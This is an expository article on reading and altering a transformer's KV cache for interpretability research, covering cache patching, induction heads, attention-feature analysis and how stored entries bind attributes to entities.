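# Inspecting a language model's computation through its cached keys and values

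## What the cache stores and how researchers read and alter it

Large language models write text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. As a transformer processes a text, each attention layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value. This store is called the KV cache, and the model uses it to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Engineers introduced the cache for speed, because without it a model would have to process the whole text again for each new token.

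Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network arrives at its output, look for intermediate results in the cache. A model that answers a two-step question presumably computes something along the way, such as a retrieved fact or a partial sum. The model can reuse this result at a later token without recomputing it only if the result appears in the text or passes through the cache. Researchers therefore decode the cached vectors. They also delete the vectors or replace them with vectors from another run, and observe the effect on the answer.

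### From the residual stream to a cache entry

At each token position the model maintains one running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that depends only on which token it is, and each layer adds its output to it. A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on every position separately, and the attention part moves information between positions. Attention is divided into heads, each with its own weight matrices. Write h_j for the residual vector at position j as it enters a layer, after a normalisation step that fixes its scale. A head computes three projections of it, a query, a key and a value:

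q_j = W_Q h_j,  k_j = W_K h_j,  v_j = W_V h_j

To produce its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query q_i with the key of every position up to i and divides by the square root of d, the number of components in a key. The softmax function turns these match scores into weights, and the weights multiply the values:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum over all m ≤ i of exp(s_im))

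o_i = sum over all j ≤ i of a_ij v_j

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. An output matrix W_O maps this average back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the vector at position i. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equations for current decoder models, with one addition for position, described below.

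The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. No position attends to a later one, so at every layer the residual vector at position j depends only on tokens 1 to j. Appending a token therefore leaves all earlier keys and values unchanged, which is why the model can store and reuse them. Raschka, who writes about how to build language models, illustrates this with the prompt "Time flies". In the first pass, called prefill, the model processes both tokens and fills the cache at every layer. Suppose it then selects "fast". In the next pass, which begins decoding, it processes only "fast". It computes one new query, key and value per head, compares the query with the stored keys and the new one, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The cache doesn't store queries, because each query is used only to compute attention for its own position.

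When the model processes "fast", it has only that token's embedding and the cache. The residual vectors at "Time" and "flies" are gone. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) describes the cache of a transformer as the only route from earlier positions to later ones. The new token also carries some information about the earlier text, since the model chose it based on that text, but a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits. By comparison, the cache of Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, grows by 139,264 bytes per token (34 layers, 4 key-value heads, 256 components, keys and values, two bytes each). Below, "cache entry" means the keys and values at one position, in one layer or in all of them as stated.

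"Key" and "value" also have a second meaning in interpretability work, which often describes feed-forward layers as "key-value memories". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for such a layer, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and uses the resulting activations to weight the rows of a second matrix. Those rows are the "values". They are parameters fixed by training and are the same for every prompt, whereas a cache entry belongs to one token in one text and exists only for the duration of that text.

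### A worked example

In a simple example, an attention head reads from two stored positions. Their match scores with the current query are 1 and 0, and their values are single numbers, 8 and 2. Since exp(1) is 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 2.718/3.718 = 0.731 and 1/3.718 = 0.269, and the output is 0.731 × 8 + 0.269 × 2 = 6.39. The table gives this output and the results of three changes to the cache.

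| Change to the cache | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 and 0.269 | 6.39 |
| First value 5 in place of 8 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 4.19 |
| The two keys exchanged, values left in place | 0.269 and 0.731 | 3.61 |
| First entry deleted | second position only: 1 | 2.00 |

Replacing a value changes the content the head reads, and the output shifts by the change in value times the attention weight (3 × 0.731 = 2.19). Replacing a key leaves the values unchanged but changes which position the head reads. The output alone doesn't show which was replaced, since setting the first value to 4.21 would also have given 3.61. Researchers therefore have to patch keys and values separately to find out which of them holds a piece of information.

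### What the cache adds to the residual stream

The cache adds no information to what the residual vectors contain, because keys and values are projections of those vectors. Qasim and colleagues tested this by recording the cached entries and the residual vectors from the same run and recomputing the keys and values from the residual vectors. The maximum difference was exactly zero in every layer with ordinary full attention. They then had six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters explain why the sky is blue, once with the cache and once reprocessing the entire text at each step. With greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, but generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

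Their memory-saving scheme goes further and keeps a single residual vector per token for all layers. However, the keys and values of layer 20, for example, come from the residual vector that enters layer 20, which already includes what the lower layers fetched from other positions. To compute these deeper entries from one early vector, the model has to rerun the layers in between, including their reads from earlier positions.

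A layer's keys and values also do not fully determine the residual vector they are computed from. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a residual vector of 896 components and two key-value heads of 64, so each layer stores 128 numbers of keys and 128 of values per token. The projections to these 256 numbers drop much of the vector, and later tokens cannot read the dropped part at that layer. So a fact that a researcher finds in the residual stream at some token may be unavailable to every later token, at least at that layer. A fact found in the cache entry is available to later tokens, though they may not use it.

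In April 2026, a month after the paper by Qasim and colleagues, Chodavarapu and Xu reported an apparently opposite result in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B in the 16-bit format FP16 on 700 grade-school mathematics problems, using five random seeds and three ways of picking tokens, each time with and without the cache. All 31,500 pairs of outputs differed somewhere. When they repeated the comparison in the 32-bit format FP32, on 600 problems per model, every pair matched token for token.

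Both results can be correct. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The proof by Qasim and colleagues explicitly assumes that both computations use the same order of operations, but cached and uncached runs often do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, had already given an example. An attention program that handles tokens in blocks of 32 needs four blocks for a text of 128 tokens. If 80 of those tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, and the program handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks plus two and adds the numbers in a different order. The lab wrote programs that keep the order the same. With these, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 1,000 identical completions of one prompt, where the standard programs had produced 80 different ones. That test mainly concerned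 varying server load, but the same remedy works for caching, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that combines such programs with cached prompts. The differences therefore come from rounding, and the cache holds no information of its own.

It is hard to tell how large the FP16 effect is. Chodavarapu and Xu compare the two runs' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence is above 10 in their main results, which cover 128 tokens, but about 0.11 in a second set covering 32 tokens, where roughly 1% of choices flipped. Part of this gap is probably because the two runs continue different texts once they have produced different tokens. If the 1% figure is a rate per token, the 180 tokens of the sky-is-blue test would contain about two flips, so a clean result there is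 weak evidence against the effect.

Chodavarapu and Xu also claim, on weaker evidence, that the error is in the cache and not in the residual stream. They inserted residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached run at the first decoding step, which repaired nothing. But an uncached run recomputes everything from the tokens at the next step, so the insertion does not carry over to later steps. They call their claim an argument by elimination and say that the missing experiment is to patch the cache directly.

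Researchers who patch the cache should run the unpatched comparison through the same code as the patched run. They should also check that replacing a run's cached entries with its own leaves the output unchanged. If the output changes, small effects from patching may be rounding error.

### Reading stored states

The simplest thing to inspect is a head's attention pattern, the table of its weights a_ij. The pattern shows which positions the head draws on, but not what information it gets from them. For example, a position with weight 0.9 and a value close to zero contributes almost nothing. The weights must also add up to one, so even when no position holds anything useful for the head, the weight has to go somewhere, often to a token that researchers call an attention sink. Attention patterns are therefore best used to suggest where to intervene.

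The logit lens takes the residual vector from a middle layer and passes it through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. Suppose a question requires the model to find a country first and then its capital. If the lens ranks the country's name near the top at some token before the answer, the model has very probably computed it there. The lens has the advantage of needing no training, so it cannot have learned the answer itself. However, it assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same directions as the last layer, so it can miss a result that is present in another form. It also reads the residual stream rather than the cache, so it doesn't show whether the key and value projections preserve what it finds.

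Researchers can translate a stored value vector v_j into the tokens it promotes. The product W_O v_j is exactly what a head adds to the residual stream when it puts all its attention weight on position j. Multiplying this product by the vocabulary matrix shows which tokens it directly promotes, but not its effects through later layers. This doesn't work for keys, because a key has an effect only through its product with a query. The natural object to study for keys is the combined matrix W_Q^T W_K, which determines which pairs of residual-stream directions match.

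Linear probes can find information that doesn't correspond to a vocabulary token. A researcher collects stored vectors from many texts, labels each with a property (say, whether a running total is even), and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. High accuracy on new texts shows that the property is present and linearly readable, but it may not show that the model computed anything. Ye and colleagues include a control that many probing studies lack, a transformer with random weights. Classifiers trained on feed-forward activations scored 0.80 for a random-weight version of Gemma-2-2B and 0.83 for the trained model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.84 and 0.88. Random projections presumably preserve which words the text contains, and the words are enough to predict many properties. The test did not use cache entries, but probes trained on the cache are open to the same problem.

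A probe that passes this control still shows only that the information is available. Suppose a value vector has two components and W_O multiplies the second by zero. If the second component encodes the running total perfectly, a probe can recover the total perfectly, but changing that component will not alter the output. In a real model, a probe can likewise decode information that has no effect on the output when no later query matches the key, when later layers do not use the direction the head writes to, or when the decoded property is only correlated with another property that the model does use.

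Conversely, a decoder can account for nearly all of a stored vector and still miss the part on which the output depends. Qasim and colleagues reduced the key and value projections of two small models from 64 dimensions to the 32 strongest. This kept over 95% of the spectral energy (the sum of squared singular values), but only 5 to 15% of the generated tokens still matched the original output.

### Altering stored states

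Researchers can only tell whether the model uses an entry by intervening. The crudest intervention is to delete the entries of certain tokens and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model either did not need those entries or had a copy elsewhere. A changed answer is harder to interpret than it seems, because softmax shifts the deleted entries' weight to the remaining positions, and the model may never have been trained on text with such gaps. In the worked example, deletion moved the output from 6.39 to 2.00, further than either of the other changes did, and the head then put all its weight on the second position.

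The apparent effect of discarding cache entries depends a good deal on how it is measured. Qasim and colleagues tried five published methods for discarding less important entries, on contexts of 512 tokens. Only 5 to 28% of the generated tokens matched the full-cache output, even with three quarters of the entries kept. Token match is a severe test because one different word early on can change the rest of the text. When they restricted the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 to the last 64 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 26.5 to 65.3, but its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, stayed at 39.4%.

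Cache patching avoids the gap by replacing chosen entries in a target run with plausible ones, taken from the same positions in a donor run. The donor may be the same model with a slightly different prompt or, as in the work of Loos and Eberle, a different version of the model with the same prompt. Loos and Eberle patch in both directions. Placing the donor's entries into a run that lacks some behaviour tests whether the entries are enough to produce it, and overwriting the entries in a run that has the behaviour tests whether it depends on them. Researchers who patch other parts of a network call these set-ups denoising and noising, respectively.

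The usual score is the recovered fraction of the difference:

recovery = (patched − target) / (donor − target)

where each term is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the donor's answer. Zero means that the patch did nothing and one that the target now behaves like the donor. Recoveries from separate patches do not add up like shares. Let the donor in the worked example have both the value 5 and the exchanged keys, which gives it an output of 2.81. Patching only the value then recovers 61% of the difference and patching only the keys 77%. The excess over 100% arises because the effect of a value depends on the weight it meets.

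A successful patch shows that the difference between the donor's entries and the target's, at those places and in that context, causes the change in output. It does not show what the entries represent, because a patch replaces the whole vector. If the donor prompt concerns another person as well as another number, the patch transfers information about both. Careful experiments therefore use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. A null result is also ambiguous, because when two positions hold the same result, overwriting either one may change nothing. Mixing entries from two runs can also create a state that no actual text would produce.

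The effect of a patch depends on how many layers it covers. If a researcher replaces the entry for one position in layer 10 only, later tokens read the donor's key and value in that layer. In layer 11 and above they still read the target's entries for that position, because the model computes these from the target's residual vector, which the patch did not change. Information that the model stores at several depths will survive this patch, so a null result from one layer is weak evidence. Replacing the position's entries in all layers removes everything that later tokens can read from it directly. If the researcher instead replaces the residual vector on entry to layer 10, the model recomputes that position's entries in layer 10 and above from the donor's vector, and the entries in lower layers stay the same.

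Positions after the patched one matter just as much, because they attended to the original entry during prefill and their own entries still contain any information drawn from it. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed one field in a prompt and compared two repairs of the old cache. Refreshing only the field's own entries recovered essentially none of the change in the decision (−0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B), while recomputing everything after the field recovered all of it. A researcher who tried only the first repair might have concluded that the decision did not depend on the field.

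Finally, a cache patch does not directly change the residual stream at the position the model is currently processing. Whichever model processes the last prompt token predicts the first answer token from its own residual stream at that position. When Loos and Eberle want the donor's cache entry for the last prompt token but the target's prediction, they have to run both models on that token.

### Architectures that store something else

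On long texts, the cache can become the main memory bottleneck, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). Several variants of attention shrink the cache. These variants change what researchers can read and patch, as does the usual way of encoding position.

Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of components of each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. This makes the match score reflect how far apart two tokens are. The cache normally stores keys after this rotation, and values are not rotated. Researchers can therefore copy a value from position 12 to position 20 unchanged, but they must rotate a key by eight more steps, or it will match as if it were still at position 12. They can avoid this problem by using donor and target prompts with the same number of tokens.

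With grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. SmolLM2-135M has nine query heads and three key-value heads, and in Mistral-7B four query heads share each key-value head. Each query head has its own attention pattern, but patching a key alters the patterns of the whole group, and a cached value reaches the residual stream through a different part of W_O for each head. In multi-query attention, all query heads share a single key-value head. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V2 uses, stores a compressed vector and expands it into keys and values when needed. Qasim and colleagues cite a memory saving of 93.3%. Replacing the compressed vector changes both keys and values, so changing only one of them requires intervening after the expansion.

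In sliding-window layers, a token can attend only to a fixed length of recent text. An early token can then influence a much later one only through intermediate positions or through the layers that still attend to the full context. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding windows. The recomputed values there still matched the cached ones exactly, but the keys did not. Qasim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to positions being counted from the start of the window.

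Some recent models depart further from the standard design by using layers that don't store a separate entry for each token. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models that Loos and Eberle patched, 24 of the 32 attention layers use a form of linear attention that keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the layer updates with every token. A researcher can't decode, delete or replace the entry for token 12 alone in such a layer, and can only exchange the whole state as it stood after a given token, including everything accumulated from earlier tokens.

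## Induction heads and keys that record the preceding token

The simplest case of a computed result in the cache is a key that records which token came before its own. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found attention heads that make this kind of guess for almost any pair of consecutive tokens, even random ones, and named them induction heads.

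### How the model gets from A to B

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. In a two-layer model, the steps for the text "A B … A" are:

1. While the model processes B, a first-layer head attends to the position before it and copies the identity of A into the residual stream at B. Researchers call this a previous-token head.
2. The second layer computes its key and value for B from a residual vector that now contains both B and the copy of A. The induction head's key matrix picks up the copy of A, and its value matrix picks up B.
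3. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry A. The best match is the key at B. The key at the first A records whatever token came before that.
4. The head puts most of its weight on B, and the value stored there raises the probability of B as the next token.

The model stores the key at B when it processes B, before A appears again. On this account, deleting the first A's entry from the second layer's cache would have little effect, because the key at B already holds the information used for the match. If there is no earlier A, the head puts its attention weight on the first token of the text, from which it reads almost nothing.

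A one-layer model cannot form an induction head because it computes the key at B from B's embedding and position alone. An induction head should attend from the last A to B only when A comes immediately before B. But changing the text from "A B … A" to "C B … A" changes neither the key at B nor the query at the last A, so the match score between them stays the same.

Elhage and colleagues studied what one-layer models learn instead. They used models without feed-forward layers so that they could multiply out the weights. Such a model combines statistics about adjacent tokens with rules of the form "if *keep* occurred earlier and the current word is *in*, predict *mind*". Ten of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied earlier tokens to places where they were plausible. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the mistaken "keep … in bay", because its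 attention depends on the first two words and its output only on the first and last.

### Composition through keys, queries and values

When a later head reads what an earlier head has written, Elhage and colleagues speak of composition. Let e_X be the embedding of token X, and let P = W_O W_V be the matrix that determines what the previous-token head copies. Let M = W_Q^T W_K be the induction head's combined query-key matrix. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on the preceding token, and Z is the token before the second A, the residual vectors entering the second layer are

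at B: e_B + P e_A

at the second A: e_A + P e_Z

Leaving out normalisation and scaling, the match score between the two positions is

(e_A + P e_Z)^T M (e_B + P e_A) = e_A^T M e_B + e_A^T M P e_A + (P e_Z)^T M e_B + (P e_Z)^T M P e_A

A one-layer model has only the term e_A^T M e_B. K-composition, in which the earlier head changes the key, adds the term e_A^T M P e_A. This term compares the current token with the token before B, and it is large for every A if MP matches tokens with themselves. Q-composition, in which the earlier head changes the query, adds the term (P e_Z)^T M e_B, and the last term combines the two. V-composition changes only the content that the later head moves, not its attention pattern. The later head's value matrix reads P e_A, so the head passes on a token from one position further back.

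To find out which kinds a trained model uses, Elhage and colleagues compared the size of each product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition the measure is ‖MP‖ / (‖M‖ ‖P‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, minus the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they examined, only K-composition was substantial, and it linked one first-layer head to several second-layer heads. (They later corrected the diagram of these scores because of a bug in their linear-algebra library.)

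Two further checks support the account. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so ordinary language statistics could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy. They also examined the matching and copying matrices. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have positive eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for all the induction heads. They note that positive eigenvalues do not strictly prove copying, but the way they selected the heads did not guarantee this result.

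### From small models to large ones

Less than three months later, the same group proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, and tracked this difference through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

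The score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Heads that continued repeated random sequences appeared in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before the first "Mrs Potter". During this window, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, which is an error an induction head would cause. The timing alone is weak evidence, though, since other mechanisms could have formed in the same window.

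A second experiment bears directly on the cache. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the preceding position's key into the current one:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. Take the text "X A B C A" and a head whose query for A scores 8 against an unmixed A key and 0 against all others. With s = 0.25, the scores at the five positions are 0, 2, 6, 0 and 2, and softmax puts 96% of the weight on B. A single layer can now do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. What the ordinary one-layer model lacked was a key that depends on the preceding token.

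The strongest evidence comes from ablation, in which Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from a trained model. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Removing any one of most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction can improve more by using context.

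| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, a rating of "medium" looks generous for the second claim. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them and had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run, compared with 200 for the small models. They also note that large models have room for other kinds of composed heads, which might form at the same time and together contribute more than induction heads do. The score is also a poor measure of how large models use context. It was nearly the same for a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Most of the large models'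 advantage arose within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out because its comparison starts at token 50.

The 13-billion-parameter model contained heads that continued random sequences but also did something more abstract. When the same passage appeared in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Olsson and colleagues suspected that such heads match on meaning, whereas simpler ones match on exact tokens, but they couldn't reverse-engineer them. They also saw signs in GPT-2 of a variant of the induction head that relies on Q-composition and stored positions.

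*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) calls the evidence for induction heads robust, but says that relatively little is known about why a model has several of them and why they appear so suddenly.

### Explaining a match in terms of features

In a large model, a key contains far more than a copy of one token, so researchers need a way to break it down. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the texts in which they are active. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used them to explain match scores in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Let x_i be the strength of feature f_i at the query position, and y_j the strength of feature f_j at the key position.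 The score is then

score = sum over all i and j of x_i y_j (f_i^T W_Q^T W_K f_j) + terms for bias and error

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features, and the researchers list the pairs by size.

In one example, the first sentence of the prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally", and the second breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". At the first "Sally", certain heads play the role of the previous-token head. They attend to "Aunt" because features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, and they write a feature meaning roughly "the last token was Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their attention scores come partly from a general preference for names and partly from a specific match with features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The values at "Sally" then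 promote "Sally" as the next word.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their match scores, which in effect edited the keys at that position and left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to edit between 3 and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate for the edits.

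This confirms the two-step structure described in 2021 in a much larger model, at least for one prompt. But the key at "Sally" records something closer to "name of an aunt" than to a bare copy of the preceding token, and many heads are involved. Queries and keys also still match on specific tokens. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" in the query match features for "token after Mary" in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features match each other independently. These results don't show what share of in-context learning induction heads account for in such a model.

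Kamath and colleagues state several limits of their method. It explains scores before softmax, but a position's weight also depends on the scores of other positions, and researchers still have to search by hand for the features that suppressed those scores. In some cases the error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, hide the source of a feature. The "Aunt Sally" analysis also leaves out position, so it doesn't explain how attention from "Sally" would go to the nearest title if the text contained several. The labels describe what a head does on one prompt, and the head may do other things on other prompts.

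Other groups have started to extend the approach. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a different method to find interpretable parts of the query-key space and shows how much of a score those parts leave unexplained. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, offers graphs that include attention for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

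### Keys that attract many queries

In the "Mary Sue" example, part of the score came from a constant query-side bias that favoured names in general, so a key can attract attention whatever the current token is. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the model's weights to search for features whose keys attract attention from many queries. They project each feature through the next layer's query and key matrices and compute its score with every other feature. A softmax then divides each query feature's attention among all features as keys. They call a feature a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

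By this definition, 2.9% of features are key hubs in Gemma-2-2B, 6.2% in Gemma-2-9B and 0.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the threshold, and at 5% they rise to 14.2%, 27.3% and 3.6%. Liu and Deng tested hubs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by deleting each one at the position where it was most active and measuring how much attention later positions gave to that position in the next layer. The deletion had not yet changed the queries at those later positions, so the whole effect must have come through the altered key. In 88 to 98% of pairs, deleting the hub changed attention more than deleting a control feature active at the same position, typically by a factor of 9 to 37.

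These ratios probably overstate the case. The control's direction vector was nearly as long as the hub's, but Liu and Deng do not report matching how strongly the two features were active, and the hub was at its peak activation. The median changes were also small, between 0.0001 and 0.003 of a query's attention, although they are averages over dozens of later positions. Liu and Deng give the size of these changes but not their direction, so the figures don't show how often attention fell as the theory predicts.

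Liu and Deng acknowledge that their simulated competition is unrealistic, because it makes each feature compete with all 16,384 or 32,768 features in the dictionary, when only a few hundred might be active at once. A larger dictionary may also split one concept into several weaker features, none of which passes the threshold, and this could partly explain the low share in Llama. The method covers only the layer directly after the feature, so it misses features that heads in later layers use. Its formula also omits rotary position encoding, so it is unsuited to finding heads that attend by distance, such as a purely positional previous-token head.

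## How stored entries keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity

A key that records the preceding token lets a model continue a repeated phrase, but it doesn't identify which attribute belongs to which entity. Suppose the prompt is "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Which city does Bob live in?" The token before each country is "of", so the preceding token can't be used to distinguish them. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to read from the entry at "Thailand" rather than the one at "France", so something must link Thailand to Bob. Researchers call the problem of linking attributes to their entities the binding problem.

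The model could connect "Bob" to "Thailand" in several ways. The entry at "Thailand" might contain the name "Bob". The entries at "Bob" and "Thailand" might share a label that depends on neither the name nor the country. Or the model might store no link and attend to whichever country appears a few tokens after "Bob". Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by moving entries around.

### Exchanging entries between prompts

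Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran this experiment mainly on Meta's LLaMA-30b. They gave the model two prompts with different names and countries. At one token in one prompt, they replaced the residual vectors at every layer with those from the same position in the other prompt. They left the vectors at all other tokens of the two statements unchanged, including later ones that the model would normally have recomputed, and then had the model process the question.

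These "context activations", as Feng and Steinhardt call them, are residual vectors, not keys and values. But they can affect the question's tokens only through keys and values, so the intervention affects the answer exactly as patching the cache at that position in all layers would. The intervention doesn't show whether the relevant information is in the keys or the values. For names, Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the vectors at the following token, because both positions carried the information.

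Suppose the donor prompt says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy, and Italy's entry replaces France's. If a country's entry contained its resident's name, Italy's would contain "Carol", and a question about Alice would match nothing. In the experiment, the model gave the new country's capital a high probability when asked about the original person, and its answers about the other person stayed the same. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country, the new name led to the new country, while a question about the removed name produced roughly equal probabilities for all the candidates. They call this property factorizability.

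Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model relies on distance. They changed the rotation of the keys to move the two names' entries past each other step by step until the entries had swapped places, and did the same with the countries. The answers would have switched if the model had relied on distance, but moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever one now came later, regardless of whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards recent tokens and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

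### Binding vectors

The remaining possibility is a shared label, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID. They propose that the model simply adds it to the vector for the word. For pair number k,

state at the name = f_E(name) + b_E(k)

state at the country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

The labels b_E(k) and b_A(k) need not be equal, as long as the model can match them. Researchers can't observe them separately from the words, but they can estimate the difference between two labels. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average state at the first country. The contributions of the individual countries cancel out, which leaves b_A(2) − b_A(1).

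Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should swap the two labels, so the model should then answer "Paris" when asked about Bob. Swapping the labels of the names instead should have the same effect, and doing both swaps should restore the original answers. The table shows the share of answers that were correct according to the unaltered text.

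| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| At the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| At the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| At both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The scoring compares only the two countries in the prompt, so a model that had merely lost the link would have scored about 0.5. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above. This is stronger evidence than replacing whole entries, because the same difference vector works for all names and countries.

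The labels also seem to lie in a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' labels, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added various combinations of binding vectors. Accuracy recovered when the new labels were far apart but stayed near 0.5 when they were close together. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads compare the labels when computing match scores.

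Binding vectors from one task often work in another. In a version of the capitals task with three people, where chance is 0.33, vectors estimated from the task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88. Vectors from prompts that list all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, those from prompts about favourite foods 0.80, and those from prompts about coloured shapes 0.71. Vectors from short biographies gave only 0.47, but in that task the attribute is a whole sentence and the method edits single tokens. The exchanges worked in all sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models, and more reliably in larger ones.

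The model can also use a swapped link in further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, the question also included which colour the resident of each city likes, and the model had to name the colour a person likes. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping the labels of only the names or only the countries lowered it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both restored it to 0.71 and 0.77.

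Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions. They had it classify film reviews by choosing a lettered option. In one prompt, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and in the other the letters were reversed. When they replaced only the vectors at the end of each option word and at the whitespace after it with those from the other prompt, the model's answers reversed almost completely. The tokens at these positions were identical in both prompts, and a label for "first option" would have been too, so the vectors must have contained information about the letter itself.

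### Looking up an address

The exchanges show that labels decide which country the model retrieves, but not how the retrieval works. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced it layer by layer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, neither seeing what the other does. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. They propose the following steps:

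1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a vector that records whether it is the first or second of its kind.
2. At "beer", it stores copies of the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle. These copies form an address. The same position also holds the ordering ID of the beer itself.
3. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model copies their ordering IDs to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer.
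4. The query computed from the pointer matches the key computed from the address. The head attends to "beer", and the value brings the beer's ordering ID to the last token.
5. This ordering ID now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the entry at "beer" again in a later layer, and this time the value brings the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. If p is the pointer and a the address, the relevant part of the match score is p^T W_Q^T W_K a. Both the query and the key depend on copies of an earlier piece of information, whereas in an induction head only the key needs a copied token.

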